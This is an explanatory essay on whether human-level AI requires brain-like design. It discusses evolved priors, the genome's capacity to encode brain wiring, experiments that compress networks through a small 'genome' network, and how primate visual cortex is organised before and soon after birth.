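# Does human-level AI need a brain-like design? Evolved priors, visual cortex and the route to general intelligence

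## What "brain-like" and "needed" mean

Human-level AI means a system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build such a system without copying the brain. Some think evolution stored knowledge about the world in the brain's wiring, and that a machine will need similar wiring, or the learning procedures that go with it, to match a person. Others expect engineers to build one by their own methods, possibly before neuroscience can explain how the brain works. Much of the argument concerns vision, because neuroscientists have studied visual cortex (the part of the brain's outer layer that processes sight) in great detail, and engineers borrowed from it in early artificial networks for recognising images.

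Children seem to learn to recognise cars from little varied experience, and this needs explaining. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later the company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that he is fairly sure he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, although a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. Artificial systems have needed far more material. The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, cites one that trained on more than ten million labelled question-and-answer pairs about images.

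A child may need so few labelled examples because evolution has already built in much of what the child would otherwise have to learn. Sutskever finds that plausible for vision but doubts it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anybody for them. Another possibility is that the child has a better learning algorithm, one that gets more out of unlabelled experience. Zador attributes a view of this kind to Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks. Or the child may get more data than it seems, since a count of labelled pictures leaves out nearly everything that reaches the eyes. These explanations can all be partly true, but only the evolutionary one gives engineers a direct reason to copy the brain's inborn structure.

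### Where a machine can resemble a brain

A machine can resemble a brain in its hardware, its learning rule, its wiring, the objectives and rewards that drive its learning, or the content it ends up with. People who call a system "brain-like" often have only one of these in mind.

The resemblance in hardware is slight. Neurons communicate mostly by brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Engineers build "neuromorphic" chips that imitate this, but most artificial neural networks run on ordinary digital processors. Their units descend from a simplified neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian of science Matthew Cobb calls that original framework "complete rubbish".

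The learning rule is the procedure that changes the connections. Most artificial networks use backpropagation, which compares the output with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each connection to reduce the error. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, describes the standard ways of propagating error as biologically implausible and says the precise rule in real synapses is still unknown. Nobody who thinks a machine needs the brain's own rule can therefore yet specify that rule.

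In this debate, a brain-like architecture usually means one whose parts and connections are arranged like the brain's. Recurrent networks, whose connections loop back so that earlier activity affects later activity, fit this description to some degree. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, fits it much less. In *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano points out that the transformer has no recurrent connections and no internal sense of time, and that its central operation multiplies one set of activities by another, which real neurons could do only awkwardly.

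Objectives and rewards determine what counts as success for the learner. For an animal, these include food, pain and perhaps novelty. For a language model in its first phase of training, the objective is to predict the next piece of text. Two systems with identical wiring and learning rules would still come to differ if only one of them were rewarded for finding food.

Finally, there is learned content. Researchers measure it by brain alignment, a score for how well a network's internal responses predict, or are arranged like, recorded brain responses to the same images. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a demanding standard. A model passes for a given brain area if it differs from the animals by no more than the animals differ from one another. They report that models reach roughly 90 per cent of the similarity between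 animals on common tests of object vision in macaques. In a frontal area of the primate brain, the best models fall far short of that similarity.

A network that resembles the brain at one level may not resemble it at another. Spiking networks have more biologically realistic units, but Feather and colleagues note that they often do worse at predicting neural responses or behaviour. One of the networks that comes near the ceiling on a standard macaque dataset is purely feedforward, even though real visual cortex is recurrent. The claim that human-level AI must be brain-like is therefore vague unless it specifies a level.

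Many people who want to learn from the brain set its hardware aside. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between a system's goal, the procedure that achieves it, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. The paper focuses on goals and procedures and treats the machinery as less relevant. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, draws much the same line in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). By "brain-inspired" he means copying or reinventing high-level data structures and algorithms, and he sees no sign that neuromorphic hardware will matter. In this sense, a brain-inspired algorithm is a learning or inference procedure taken from the brain, or matching one the brain is thought to use,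 whatever hardware it runs on.

Byrnes's best example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons in crustaceans. Biologists have its full wiring diagram, but after decades of recording and modelling they still cannot completely explain how it works. Yet its function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. Byrnes expects the same of the neocortex, the large and fairly uniform sheet that he regards as a general learning machine. He thinks its useful computation is manageable even though its details are horribly complicated. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct might have no simple specification because it helped in 500 ancestral situations and hurt in 499 others.

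The example shows that a function can be far simpler than its mechanism. It is weaker support for the claim about neocortex, because everyone knew what function to look for in the ganglion. Byrnes thinks people already vaguely understand the neocortical algorithm, but he calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

### Four claims that people run together

"Needed" is as slippery as "brain-like". At least four positions go under it, or under its denial:

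- Brain-like design is strictly necessary. Zador says so in his conclusion, at least for a machine that is to match human abilities. Robin Hiesinger, in the show notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), makes a related demand, that anything close to human-like intelligence will have to come out of a process of growth and evolution.
- Brain-like design is the only practical route. IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex* comes near this, with its forecast that the solution will emerge where AI meets the reverse engineering of the brain.
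- Brain-like design is one useful route. Hassabis and colleagues hold this view: for them biological plausibility is "a guide, not a strict requirement".
- Brain-like design is irrelevant. It is hard to find anyone who quite believes this. Buonomano comes closest, since he expects AI and neuroscience to go on diverging, but he also expects AI to keep borrowing insights.

Only a human-level system with an un-brain-like design would refute strict necessity. The practical claim is about cost and time, so steady, affordable progress by other means counts against it. One good borrowing is enough to show that the brain is a useful source, and Buonomano lists several, including reinforcement learning and convolutional networks (a kind of image network explained below). The importance of those borrowings is disputed. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying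 the brain?*, concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain while ideas flowed mostly in the other direction.

The modest claims do not establish the strong ones. Hassabis and colleagues argue that, because the space of possible designs is vast and working designs are probably very sparse in it, it is useful to study the one design known to work. That is a fair reason to study the brain, but it is a reason to study nothing else only if no other search will find a working design with a reasonable amount of resources. Training large networks on large amounts of data is one such alternative. We also can't infer from one working design how many others exist.

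Lists of what current systems do badly also don't show that AI needs a brain-like design. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) names three gaps: machines cannot interact properly with the physical world, their learning leaves them brittle, and they consume too much energy and data. The paper offers principles from neuroscience for each gap. If the diagnosis is right, the brain is a good place to look for remedies, but other remedies may exist. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a programme devoted to copying the neocortex, yet it presents its platform modestly, as an "alternative form of AI". Byrnes has grown sympathetic to the view that brain-inspired AGI is likely, but that forecast leaves other routes open.

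### Why a prior saves data

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it has seen the data. Strictly, a prior is an inductive bias in the form of probabilities over the candidate solutions, though people in this debate use the word more loosely. An evolved prior is an inductive bias that natural selection produced and the genome passes on. Some call it a "learned prior", meaning that the learning took place over generations rather than within one lifetime.

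Every learner needs some bias. Zador illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A learner that considers only straight lines will continue with 10. A learner that considers every polynomial of degree four has five coefficients to adjust and only four numbers to fit, so it can continue with 42 or any other number. Both answers are consistent with the data, and only the restriction to lines favours 10. More generally, the "no free lunch" theorem shows that every learning method does badly on some distribution of data.

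To put numbers on the saving, suppose a learner must find a rule that separates cars from everything else. It has a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is correct. It looks at m randomly drawn, correctly labelled pictures and settles on any rule that gets all of them right. The danger is that a bad rule survives by luck. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of pictures. Its chance of getting one random picture right is less than 1 − ε, so its chance of getting all m right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). With at most |H| bad rules, the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no greater than some small δ and solving for m gives a standard result of learning theory:

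m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose the learner may be wrong on a tenth of new pictures (ε = 0.1) and the procedure may fail one time in twenty (δ = 0.05). With 2^100 candidate rules, ln|H| is about 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so about 723 pictures are enough. If a prior has already cut the candidates to 2^10, or 1,024, about 99 pictures are enough. That cut is equivalent to halving the set ninety times, and each halving saves roughly seven pictures.

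These numbers are enough to guarantee success, but a lucky or clever learner may need fewer. The result also assumes that the training pictures are drawn at random from the same source as the later ones, which is hardly true of a child who sees the same few streets and then recognises cars everywhere. A good prior may also help the child recognise cars in new places, but the formula does not measure how much.

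A wrong prior can be worse than none. If the correct rule is not among the 1,024, the learner will never find it, however many pictures it sees. This danger comes from excluding rules completely. A prior could instead put half its weight on the 1,024 favoured rules and spread the other half evenly over the full 2^100. A version of the same bound, with ln|H| replaced by the logarithm of one over the correct rule's prior weight, then gives about 106 pictures if the correct rule is a favoured one and about 730 if it is not. That is about seven more than with all the weight on the favoured rules in the first case, or spread evenly over the full 2^100 in the second. An evolved bias that only tilts learning is therefore much safer than one that fixes the answer, at least for an animal that may meet surroundings its ancestors did not.

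The formula also gives the same result whether the ninety halvings came from natural selection, an engineer or earlier training on related tasks. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of optimisation around the inner loop of learning within a lifetime, and says that training an artificial network has to mimic both. That helps to explain why a network might need more data than a child, but it doesn't settle whether the network must end up with the child's wiring.

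The convolutional network is the standard example of a prior that engineers built in by hand. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a first layer with one unit per pixel has 100 million connection strengths to learn if every unit connects to every pixel. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input only from a small patch, say five pixels by five, and all units share the same strengths, which leaves 25 to learn for each type of feature. This saving depends on the assumption that a pattern useful in one part of an image is useful in every part. The assumption mostly holds for photographs, but it is a hindrance when the meaning of a mark depends on its position on the page.

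### The ventral visual stream

The model for this design was the ventral visual stream, the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition. In primates it begins at V1, the primary visual cortex at the back of the brain, which receives signals from the eyes through a relay in the thalamus. It then runs through areas V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex, or IT, low on the side of the brain. Each V1 cell responds to one small patch of the visual field, its receptive field, and neighbouring cells cover neighbouring patches, so V1 forms a map of the scene. "Simple" cells respond to an edge at a particular orientation and place, while "complex" cells respond to the same orientation anywhere in a somewhat larger patch, as if they pooled the outputs of several simple cells. Further along the stream, receptive fields grow and cells respond best to more elaborate patterns, until many cells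 in IT respond to a face or some other object even when it moves or changes size. According to Hassabis and colleagues, the filtering and pooling steps in convolutional networks came from recordings of simple and complex cells, and the networks repeat those steps layer after layer in imitation of the cortical hierarchy. The imitation is loose, since real visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and the cortex has no known mechanism that keeps connection strengths identical across the visual field.

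## How much brain structure a genome can carry

Unlike a convolutional network, whose wiring comes from an engineer, an animal gets most of its brain's initial layout from its genome. The genome is small, which limits the kind of prior an animal can inherit. Zador bases his case for borrowing from the brain's inborn structure on this limit. Other writers conclude from the same limit that evolution can't have supplied much of what a trained network knows.

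### From newborn behaviour to wiring rules

Zador points out that many animals have little time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, a squirrel jumps from tree to tree within months, and a spider can hunt from the start. Even an excellent learning algorithm needs some experience, so he concludes that much of what these animals do is inborn.

His best evidence comes from a deer mouse experiment that separates inheritance from upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species foster the young of another, the young still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

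Natural selection should favour innate abilities. Zador imagines a species X whose young perform at 98 per cent of the adult level from birth, and a competitor Y whose young start at 50 per cent and need a month to catch up. If the adults do equally well, X should outcompete Y, because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. But where conditions change within a lifetime, an animal that learns may do better than one with fixed responses. Zador therefore expects a mixture of innate and learned behaviour. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees but have to learn where the local fruit grows.

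The argument is weaker for humans than for colts. Zador calls humans an outlier because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. If selection favoured competence at birth, human infants should not be so helpless. The animal cases show that a genome can carry elaborate behaviour, but they don't show how much of an adult human's ability depends on such inheritance.

Zador describes evolution as an outer loop and lifetime learning as an inner loop. In the outer loop, the number of offspring works like the reward in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and the mix of genomes shifts a little each generation. Lifetime learning can directly change synapses, the connections between neurons, but evolution can change them only by altering the genome's rules for growth.

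An artificial network that starts from random connection strengths, or weights, has no evolved structure, so its training has to do what evolution and learning do together in animals. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on labelled examples. If he is right, a fair comparison would be between the network's training data and a child's experience plus what the child inherited from its ancestors.

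### The capacity sum

The simplest way to pass on a brain would be to list its connections. Zador assumes 10^11 neurons and about a thousand synapses for each, which makes 10^14 synapses. Picking out one target neuron among 10^11 takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. The full list therefore needs

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

The human genome has about three billion bases. Each is one of four chemical letters, so it can hold at most two bits:

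3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits = 0.75 gigabytes

The list is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome. Zador puts the shortfall at a factor of at least a million, slightly more than his own figures give.

The list would not fit in the genome even under more generous assumptions. If each neuron could connect only to the nearest 10,000 cells, specifying a synapse would take about 13 bits instead of 37, and the list would still need some 220,000 times the genome's capacity. Even at one bit per synapse, it would need about 17,000 times that capacity.

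The part of the genome that could hold wiring instructions is probably much smaller than the whole. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, put the human genome at about 700 megabytes and report that at least 7 per cent of it is under purifying selection, meaning small changes there usually reduce fitness. At two bits per base, that 7 per cent comes to 49 megabytes. If all of it described wiring, the list of synapses would still be about nine million times too long to fit.

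Peck and Waxman warn against relying on such counts, because the effect of one base often depends on others. In one model they describe, every base interacts with every other, and a genome of five million bases stops evolving after only about 17 beneficial mutations because any further single change does harm. Purifying selection then acts on every base, so the usual count comes to ten million bits, although nearly all of the sequence is still as random as when it started. The 49 megabytes is thus a rough indication of how much of the genome matters, and it may be far from the amount of information that selection put there.

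A genome has room to list every connection in a small enough nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and individuals of an inbred strain have largely the same wiring. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a table with one bit for every possible pair of neurons would take about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, over 2,000 times as many, so it has room for such a table, though this doesn't prove that the worm inherits one. At a thousand synapses per neuron, a list of connections would fill a human-sized genome once the brain reached roughly 330,000 neurons, far fewer than the tens of millions in a mouse.

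Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. A genome of 6 × 10^9 bits can take at most 2^(6 × 10^9) forms. If the egg and its surroundings stay the same, genomes of this size can produce at most that many different inborn brains, which is a tiny fraction of all possible wiring diagrams. A genome therefore cannot list every connection in a brain like ours. This does not limit how large or useful a network generated by a short rule can be.

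A short rule can specify a lot of wiring. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size. Molecular markers on cell surfaces can guide one type of neuron towards another. A repeated module needs to be described only once, and neuroscientists have long speculated that the neocortex consists of many copies of a single basic circuit. Convolution is also a compact rule, because each unit connects to a small patch of the input and the units share the same connection strengths. Zador's most extreme example is an instruction to find, given the rules of Go, the network that plays the game as well as possible. This short instruction specifies an extraordinarily capable network, but following it takes an enormous amount of computation. A growing embryo needs short rules that also take little computation to follow.

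Zador thinks the bottleneck may be an advantage, because a learner with fewer adjustable parameters is less likely to fit chance patterns in its data. He cites a lungfish genome more than 40 times larger than ours as a sign that the human genome could have been bigger. But a list of every synapse in a human brain would still be about 15,000 times too long for a genome with 40 times the capacity of ours. Our ancestors' genomes could only have encoded rules for wiring the brain, not a full table of connections, so the small size of the human genome is poor evidence that natural selection preferred a tight bottleneck.

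### Networks grown from a small genome

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a compact set of rules can encode a skill. Their "p-network" (p for phenotype) is an ordinary artificial neural network that performs a task. A much smaller "g-network" (g for genome) generates the p-network's weights. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags of real neurons. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

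Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The p-network trains on its task for a short while.
2. The g-network trains to reproduce the p-network's new weights from the labels.
3. The g-network generates a fresh set of weights, and the p-network starts the next round from those.

In the image tasks, the researchers repeated this 500 times. They then tested the p-network as the g-network had generated it, before any further training. Its performance at that point is the artificial counterpart of an inborn ability.

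For handwritten digits, a g-network with 1,973 parameters (adjustable numbers) generated a p-network with 636,010, a 322-fold compression. Before any further training, the p-network identified 94 per cent of new digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 98 per cent for a network trained in the ordinary way.

| Task | Compression | Performance before further training | Ordinary network after training |
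|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | about 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | about 98% |
| Small colour photographs, ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs, ten categories | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 492-fold | near the trained score | trained score |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | near the trained score | trained score |

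In BeamRider, performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

In a control experiment with the digits, the researchers shuffled the generated weights, which kept the mixture of strong and weak connections but destroyed their arrangement. The network then performed at chance before training, so the inherited skill depended on that arrangement. It still learned markedly faster than a network with ordinary random weights. A genome could evidently speed up learning by passing on only the mixture of connection strengths, without passing on any skill.

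The compressed weights also helped with some new tasks. A g-network trained on the photographs generated starting weights for a network that had to read house numbers from street scenes. Copying all the original weights cut training from about twenty passes through the data to one, and the g-network's weights did just as well with 92 times fewer numbers to pass on. When only the first layer was transferred, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes, against 4.8 for the direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, presumably because those layers had specialised in the original ten categories. Transfer from handwritten digits to pictures of clothing also slowed learning slightly, as if the network first had to unlearn the digits.

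The HalfCheetah results give some support to the idea that a bottleneck can improve a solution. Uncompressed networks often learned to move by tumbling on their heads or sliding along on their backs, while compressed networks ran in the conventional way. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed networks recovered much sooner.

One result goes against Zador's earlier claim that inborn wiring enables animals to learn very rapidly. On the photographs, the compressed network started at a higher level, then improved at the same rate as a network that had reached that level by ordinary training. Such a head start may be enough to explain why children need so few examples, if the new task resembles the old one. The experiment gives less reason to think that inherited wiring also helps a learner gain more from each new example.

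The compression ratios also need careful interpretation. Networks like these are often so redundant that engineers can delete 90 per cent of their parameters with little loss. The photograph network's convolutional layout was fixed in advance, so the g-network did not have to encode it. Even 3,500-fold compression is far short of 600,000-fold. However, the method should compress bigger networks more. Labelling each of N neurons takes log₂N binary digits, so the smallest workable g-network grows with log N, while the number of possible connections grows with N². At 10^11 neurons, each label would need only 37 digits. Nobody knows whether a g-network near that minimum size could still specify anything as capable as a brain.

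This procedure also differs from evolution in that the g-network learns from weights the p-network has already trained, as though parents could write what they had learned into their children's DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, but argue that the net effect is similar to the Baldwin effect, in which selection favours individuals that learn a useful behaviour quickly, until the behaviour becomes inborn. However, both of their loops use gradient descent, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error, and natural selection has no such calculation. The experiment therefore shows that small genomes for these skills exist, but not how easily natural selection would find them.

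### A genome too small for trained weights

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a different lesson from the bottleneck. He disputes the claim that evolution was our "pre-training", the long first phase in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, because the leading models take up terabytes while the genome is 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins. He thinks evolution more probably found good hyperparameters (settings such as a network's size or learning speed that engineers choose before training) and good loss functions (formulas that score a learner's errors). The equivalent of training the weights would still take place within each lifetime.

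The 3-gigabyte figure is too high because it treats the genome as a text file, with a whole byte for each letter. Each letter needs only two bits, so the genome holds about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens Patel's point. The protein-coding share is less relevant, since purifying selection acts on several times as much DNA, and wiring rules may depend on regions that control when and where genes are active.

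Patel's comparison of sizes is fair if the genome has to store each weight separately, but less decisive if the weights can be compressed. He estimates that the leading models have about five trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 10 terabytes, some 13,000 times the capacity of the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues achieved compression of a few thousand-fold at best, on far simpler tasks. A language model also stores many arbitrary facts, such as names and dates, that no short rule would generate. People are therefore very unlikely to inherit anything comparable to a trained language model.

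Besides hyperparameters and loss functions, a genome could supply starting weights that already do something useful. The digit network had such weights before they were shuffled. Afterwards it had no skill but a better starting point for learning, which is closer to what Patel has in mind. A spider that can hunt from birth must inherit more than a good learning rate and a way of scoring its mistakes. How much of the human inheritance consists of reward functions is a separate dispute.

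*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives another reason to doubt that evolution did most of the learning. Quintin Pope, who writes about AI risk, is mainly arguing against a forecast that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, but his argument relies on a comparison between evolution and learning within a lifetime. If a brain makes two updates a second for a generation of twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while selection takes a single step. In most species, everything an individual learned is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He adds that AI developers do not work like evolution, since they use most of their computing on one large training run and comparatively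 little on an outer search over different learners.

Counting updates is a crude way to compare the loops. One step of selection reflects the lives and deaths of an entire population, and Zador counts quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. An inherited bias can also shape all 1.2 billion updates that follow. Still, Pope's point exposes a weakness in treating all that ancestral experience as training data, because nearly everything those animals saw and learned was lost when they died. Their genomes recorded only the effects of who reproduced and how much.

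### How many bits selection adds

Some researchers have tried to quantify that record. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an essay that brought the argument into discussions of AI, illustrates the basic idea with an example. If two parents have sixteen children and the population stays the same size, on average two of the sixteen reproduce. Selecting one eighth of the possibilities is worth three bits, because it takes three halvings to get from sixteen to two.

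Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, argues that a species with N offspring per mating pair gains less than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation over the long run, a bound he first derived in 1995. He counts information in observable traits, not in DNA. For example, a population that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed has gained one bit. The limit covers all traits combined, so the brain gets only part of it. Worden supposes 100 million generations of animals with brains and a tenth of a bit per generation for the nervous system. That gives a rough upper limit of about ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, on the design of any animal brain.

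The human brain's rapid growth took about two million years, less than 1 per cent of the time over which brains have evolved. He therefore also infers that at most a few per cent of its design is new since our primate ancestors. On this view, our larger brains mostly contain more of the same circuits.

The physicist David MacKay reached a far higher limit in 1999. As Worden describes the model, each genome is a string of G bits, which can be good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good bits. In a random population, fitness varies between individuals by on the order of √G. If only the fitter half reproduce, average fitness rises by a similar amount. Sexual reproduction then shuffles the genomes and restores the variation, so the next generation can gain as much again. A genome of 10^8 bits could therefore gain up to about 10,000 bits per generation, compared with only about one bit without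 the shuffling.

Worden calls the assumption of additive fitness absurd. An enzyme is useless if it folds wrongly, and a chain of reactions fails if one of its enzymes fails, so the effects multiply rather than add. The parts of a brain circuit also have to fit together. In his example, a trait that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20 per cent evolves in ten stages. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread, so the trait evolves at 0.03 bits per generation. But he assumes the stages happen one after another. In a sexual population, many helpful variants can spread at the same time and end up in the same descendants, which is why evolution is faster in MacKay's model.

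A more general proof gives neither man a complete victory. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure information by how far selection shifts the probable outcomes of evolution away from those that mutation and chance alone would produce. Their upper bound on the gain per generation is

k × N × C

Here N is the population size, not the number of offspring as in Worden's formula. C measures how much fitness varies within the population, and k is 2 when selection acts on both parents. The bound can exceed the early limits by a factor of up to N, but only when selection on each site is weak. With a population of 10,000 and C of 0.03, it comes to 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations that would be 6 × 10^8 bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because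 some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

The estimates therefore differ by orders of magnitude, and Worden's low figure cannot be relied on as an upper limit. A few million bits of well-chosen prior could still help a great deal. In the car-recognition example, at an error rate of one in ten, each halving of the candidate rules reduced the number of labelled pictures needed by about seven. Ten million halvings would reduce it by about 70 million if they all applied to the task, but the actual reduction would be smaller because the same inheritance has to cover breathing, balance, fear and everything else an animal's brain does. Only the study of developing brains can show how much of it goes to vision.

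## What visual cortex contains before and soon after birth

An animal can develop V1's orientation-selective cells without ever seeing an edge. In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had discovered these cells in adult cats, recorded from kittens that had never had patterned vision. They found cells that already preferred one orientation, though these responded more sluggishly than an adult's. Other researchers later disputed how many cells were sharply tuned so early, but few would now say that V1 starts out blank.

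### Edges without sight

A V1 cell's orientation preference comes from how it collects its inputs. The relay cells in the thalamus have roughly circular receptive fields. ON cells fire when their spot gets lighter, and OFF cells fire when it gets darker. If a V1 cell takes input from a row of ON cells alongside a row of OFF cells, it responds to an edge that runs between the two rows.

The genome could produce this arrangement by supplying a learning rule and neural activity to learn from. In *Mechanisms for spontaneous symmetry breaking in developing visual cortex*, Fumarola, Hein and Miller (2021) report that orientation selectivity develops without visual experience but depends on normal spontaneous activity, firing that continues in the thalamus and V1 even in the dark. Some of this activity starts in the retina, where bursts of firing spread from cell to cell before the eyes work. These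 retinal waves make nearby cells fire together, so the timing of the firing carries information about which cells are neighbours.

The usual candidate for the learning rule is Hebb's, under which a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends are active together. Suppose a V1 cell's activity is the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its connection. Averaged over many bursts, the strength of connection i then changes in proportion to

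Σⱼ Cᵢⱼwⱼ

Here wⱼ is the strength of connection j, and Cᵢⱼ measures how much inputs i and j fire together. An input therefore gains strength if it tends to fire with inputs that are already strong.

For an edge detector to form, ON inputs must be stronger in some places and OFF inputs in others. Let s be the ON strength minus the OFF strength at a place. Let D be the correlation between inputs of the same type minus the correlation between inputs of opposite types. Under Hebb's rule, s at each place grows in proportion to the sum of D times s over all places.

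Suppose there are just two neighbouring places, and D is 1 within a place and −0.5 between them. If ON is stronger in both, s is (1, 1) and grows at a rate of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If ON is stronger in one and OFF in the other, s is (1, −1) and grows at a rate of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The mixed pattern grows three times as fast, so the cell becomes an edge detector.

D doesn't seem to turn negative in real animals, which counts against this theory. In young ferrets, at the age when orientation selectivity develops, researchers found that inputs of the same type fired together more than inputs of opposite types at every distance. If D between the two places is +0.5 instead of −0.5, the uniform pattern develops and the cell responds to light or dark at any orientation.

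Fumarola and colleagues get around this by adding competition among the connections that leave each relay cell. Every relay cell keeps a fixed total output strength, so ON cells can't take over all of V1. Oriented cells then emerge without any negative D, provided that the connections within V1 reach far enough. If they are too short, cells can signal where something is but not how it is tilted. Depending on the model's settings, either every cell ends up preferring the same orientation or the preference changes across the surface of V1, as it does in every non-rodent species studied. The model shows that Hebbian learning could produce oriented cells, but nobody yet knows how relay cells actually compete.

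On this account, V1's edge filters are an indirect evolved prior. The animal inherits a source of practice signals and a rule for learning from them, rather than a list of connections. Fumarola and colleagues compare this to pre-training an artificial network on generic data before training it on the data of interest.

Vision can then alter what this early activity sets up. When Hubel and Wiesel kept one of a kitten's eyes closed during its first months, most V1 cells ended up responding only to the open eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had little effect. The map of visual space is much harder to disturb. In *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review of how the cortex develops, Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) note that closing one eye changes the two eyes' territories in V1 but leaves its map intact. Monkeys deprived of form vision keep their maps, and so do people born blind. Chemical gradients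 lay out the axes of these maps before spontaneous activity refines them. According to the review, only disrupting the genes that pattern the cortex distorts the overall layout.

### The layout of newborn monkeys' visual areas

The maps beyond V1 also appear very early. In *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2017) scanned two macaques at 10 and 18 days old with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood supply. Films of faces and scenes evoked almost no response at that age, except in the thalamic relay and weakly in part of V1, so they looked for parts of the brain whose activity rose and fell together while the monkeys had nothing to watch. They compared the results with ordinary visual maps of the same two animals at more than 18 months.

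All 16 visual areas they tested were already distinct. Activity in each area correlated best with its counterpart in the opposite hemisphere, less well with that counterpart's neighbours, and least with areas further away. Blurring between adjacent areas can't explain this, since the two hemispheres are far apart. When the researchers grouped areas by how strongly their activity correlated, they recovered both the ventral stream and the dorsal stream, the chain of areas that runs up into parietal cortex. The motion area MT fell into the dorsal group, as it does in adults, even though it lies next to ventral areas.

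They also recovered much of the map inside each area. They divided the central 10 degrees of V1's map into eight bands, from the centre of gaze outwards, and found which band each point elsewhere in visual cortex correlated with most. The resulting maps differed by 2.2 degrees on average from those measured directly when the monkeys were older. The same indirect method was off by 1.4 degrees when the monkeys were about three years old, so much of the newborn discrepancy may come from the method.

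This evidence comes from only two monkeys, which already had 10 or 18 days of visual experience. Still, it's hard to see how so little experience could have built the whole layout when pictures barely activated these areas. Correlated activity is weaker evidence of what the cells in each area would respond to than it is of the layout.

A genome could specify many maps with little information if each map seeded the next. Arcaro and Livingstone propose in their review that V1 projects to the adjacent cortex in mirror image, that this second map does the same, and so on until the maps fill the available space. The genome would then need to specify only the primary areas. *Topographic organization across foveal visual areas in macaques* describes a similar "two-seeds" theory, in which V1 and MT form first and the maps around them organise themselves under two rules: cells in adjacent columns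 must have overlapping receptive fields, and the direction of the map must not reverse within an area. These are short wiring rules of the kind Zador argues the genome must encode.

A map of visual space also biases what each patch of cortex can learn. Cells that cover the centre of gaze have small receptive fields, so they respond best to fine detail and short or curved contours, while cells that cover the edge of vision respond best to coarse patterns and long straight lines. Monkeys look straight at faces, which are full of curves, and regions selective for faces later develop in cortex that represents the centre of gaze. Regions selective for scenes develop in cortex that represents the periphery. In the newborn scans, activity at the future site of one face region already correlated best with the centre of V1's map, about six months before the site responded selectively to faces.

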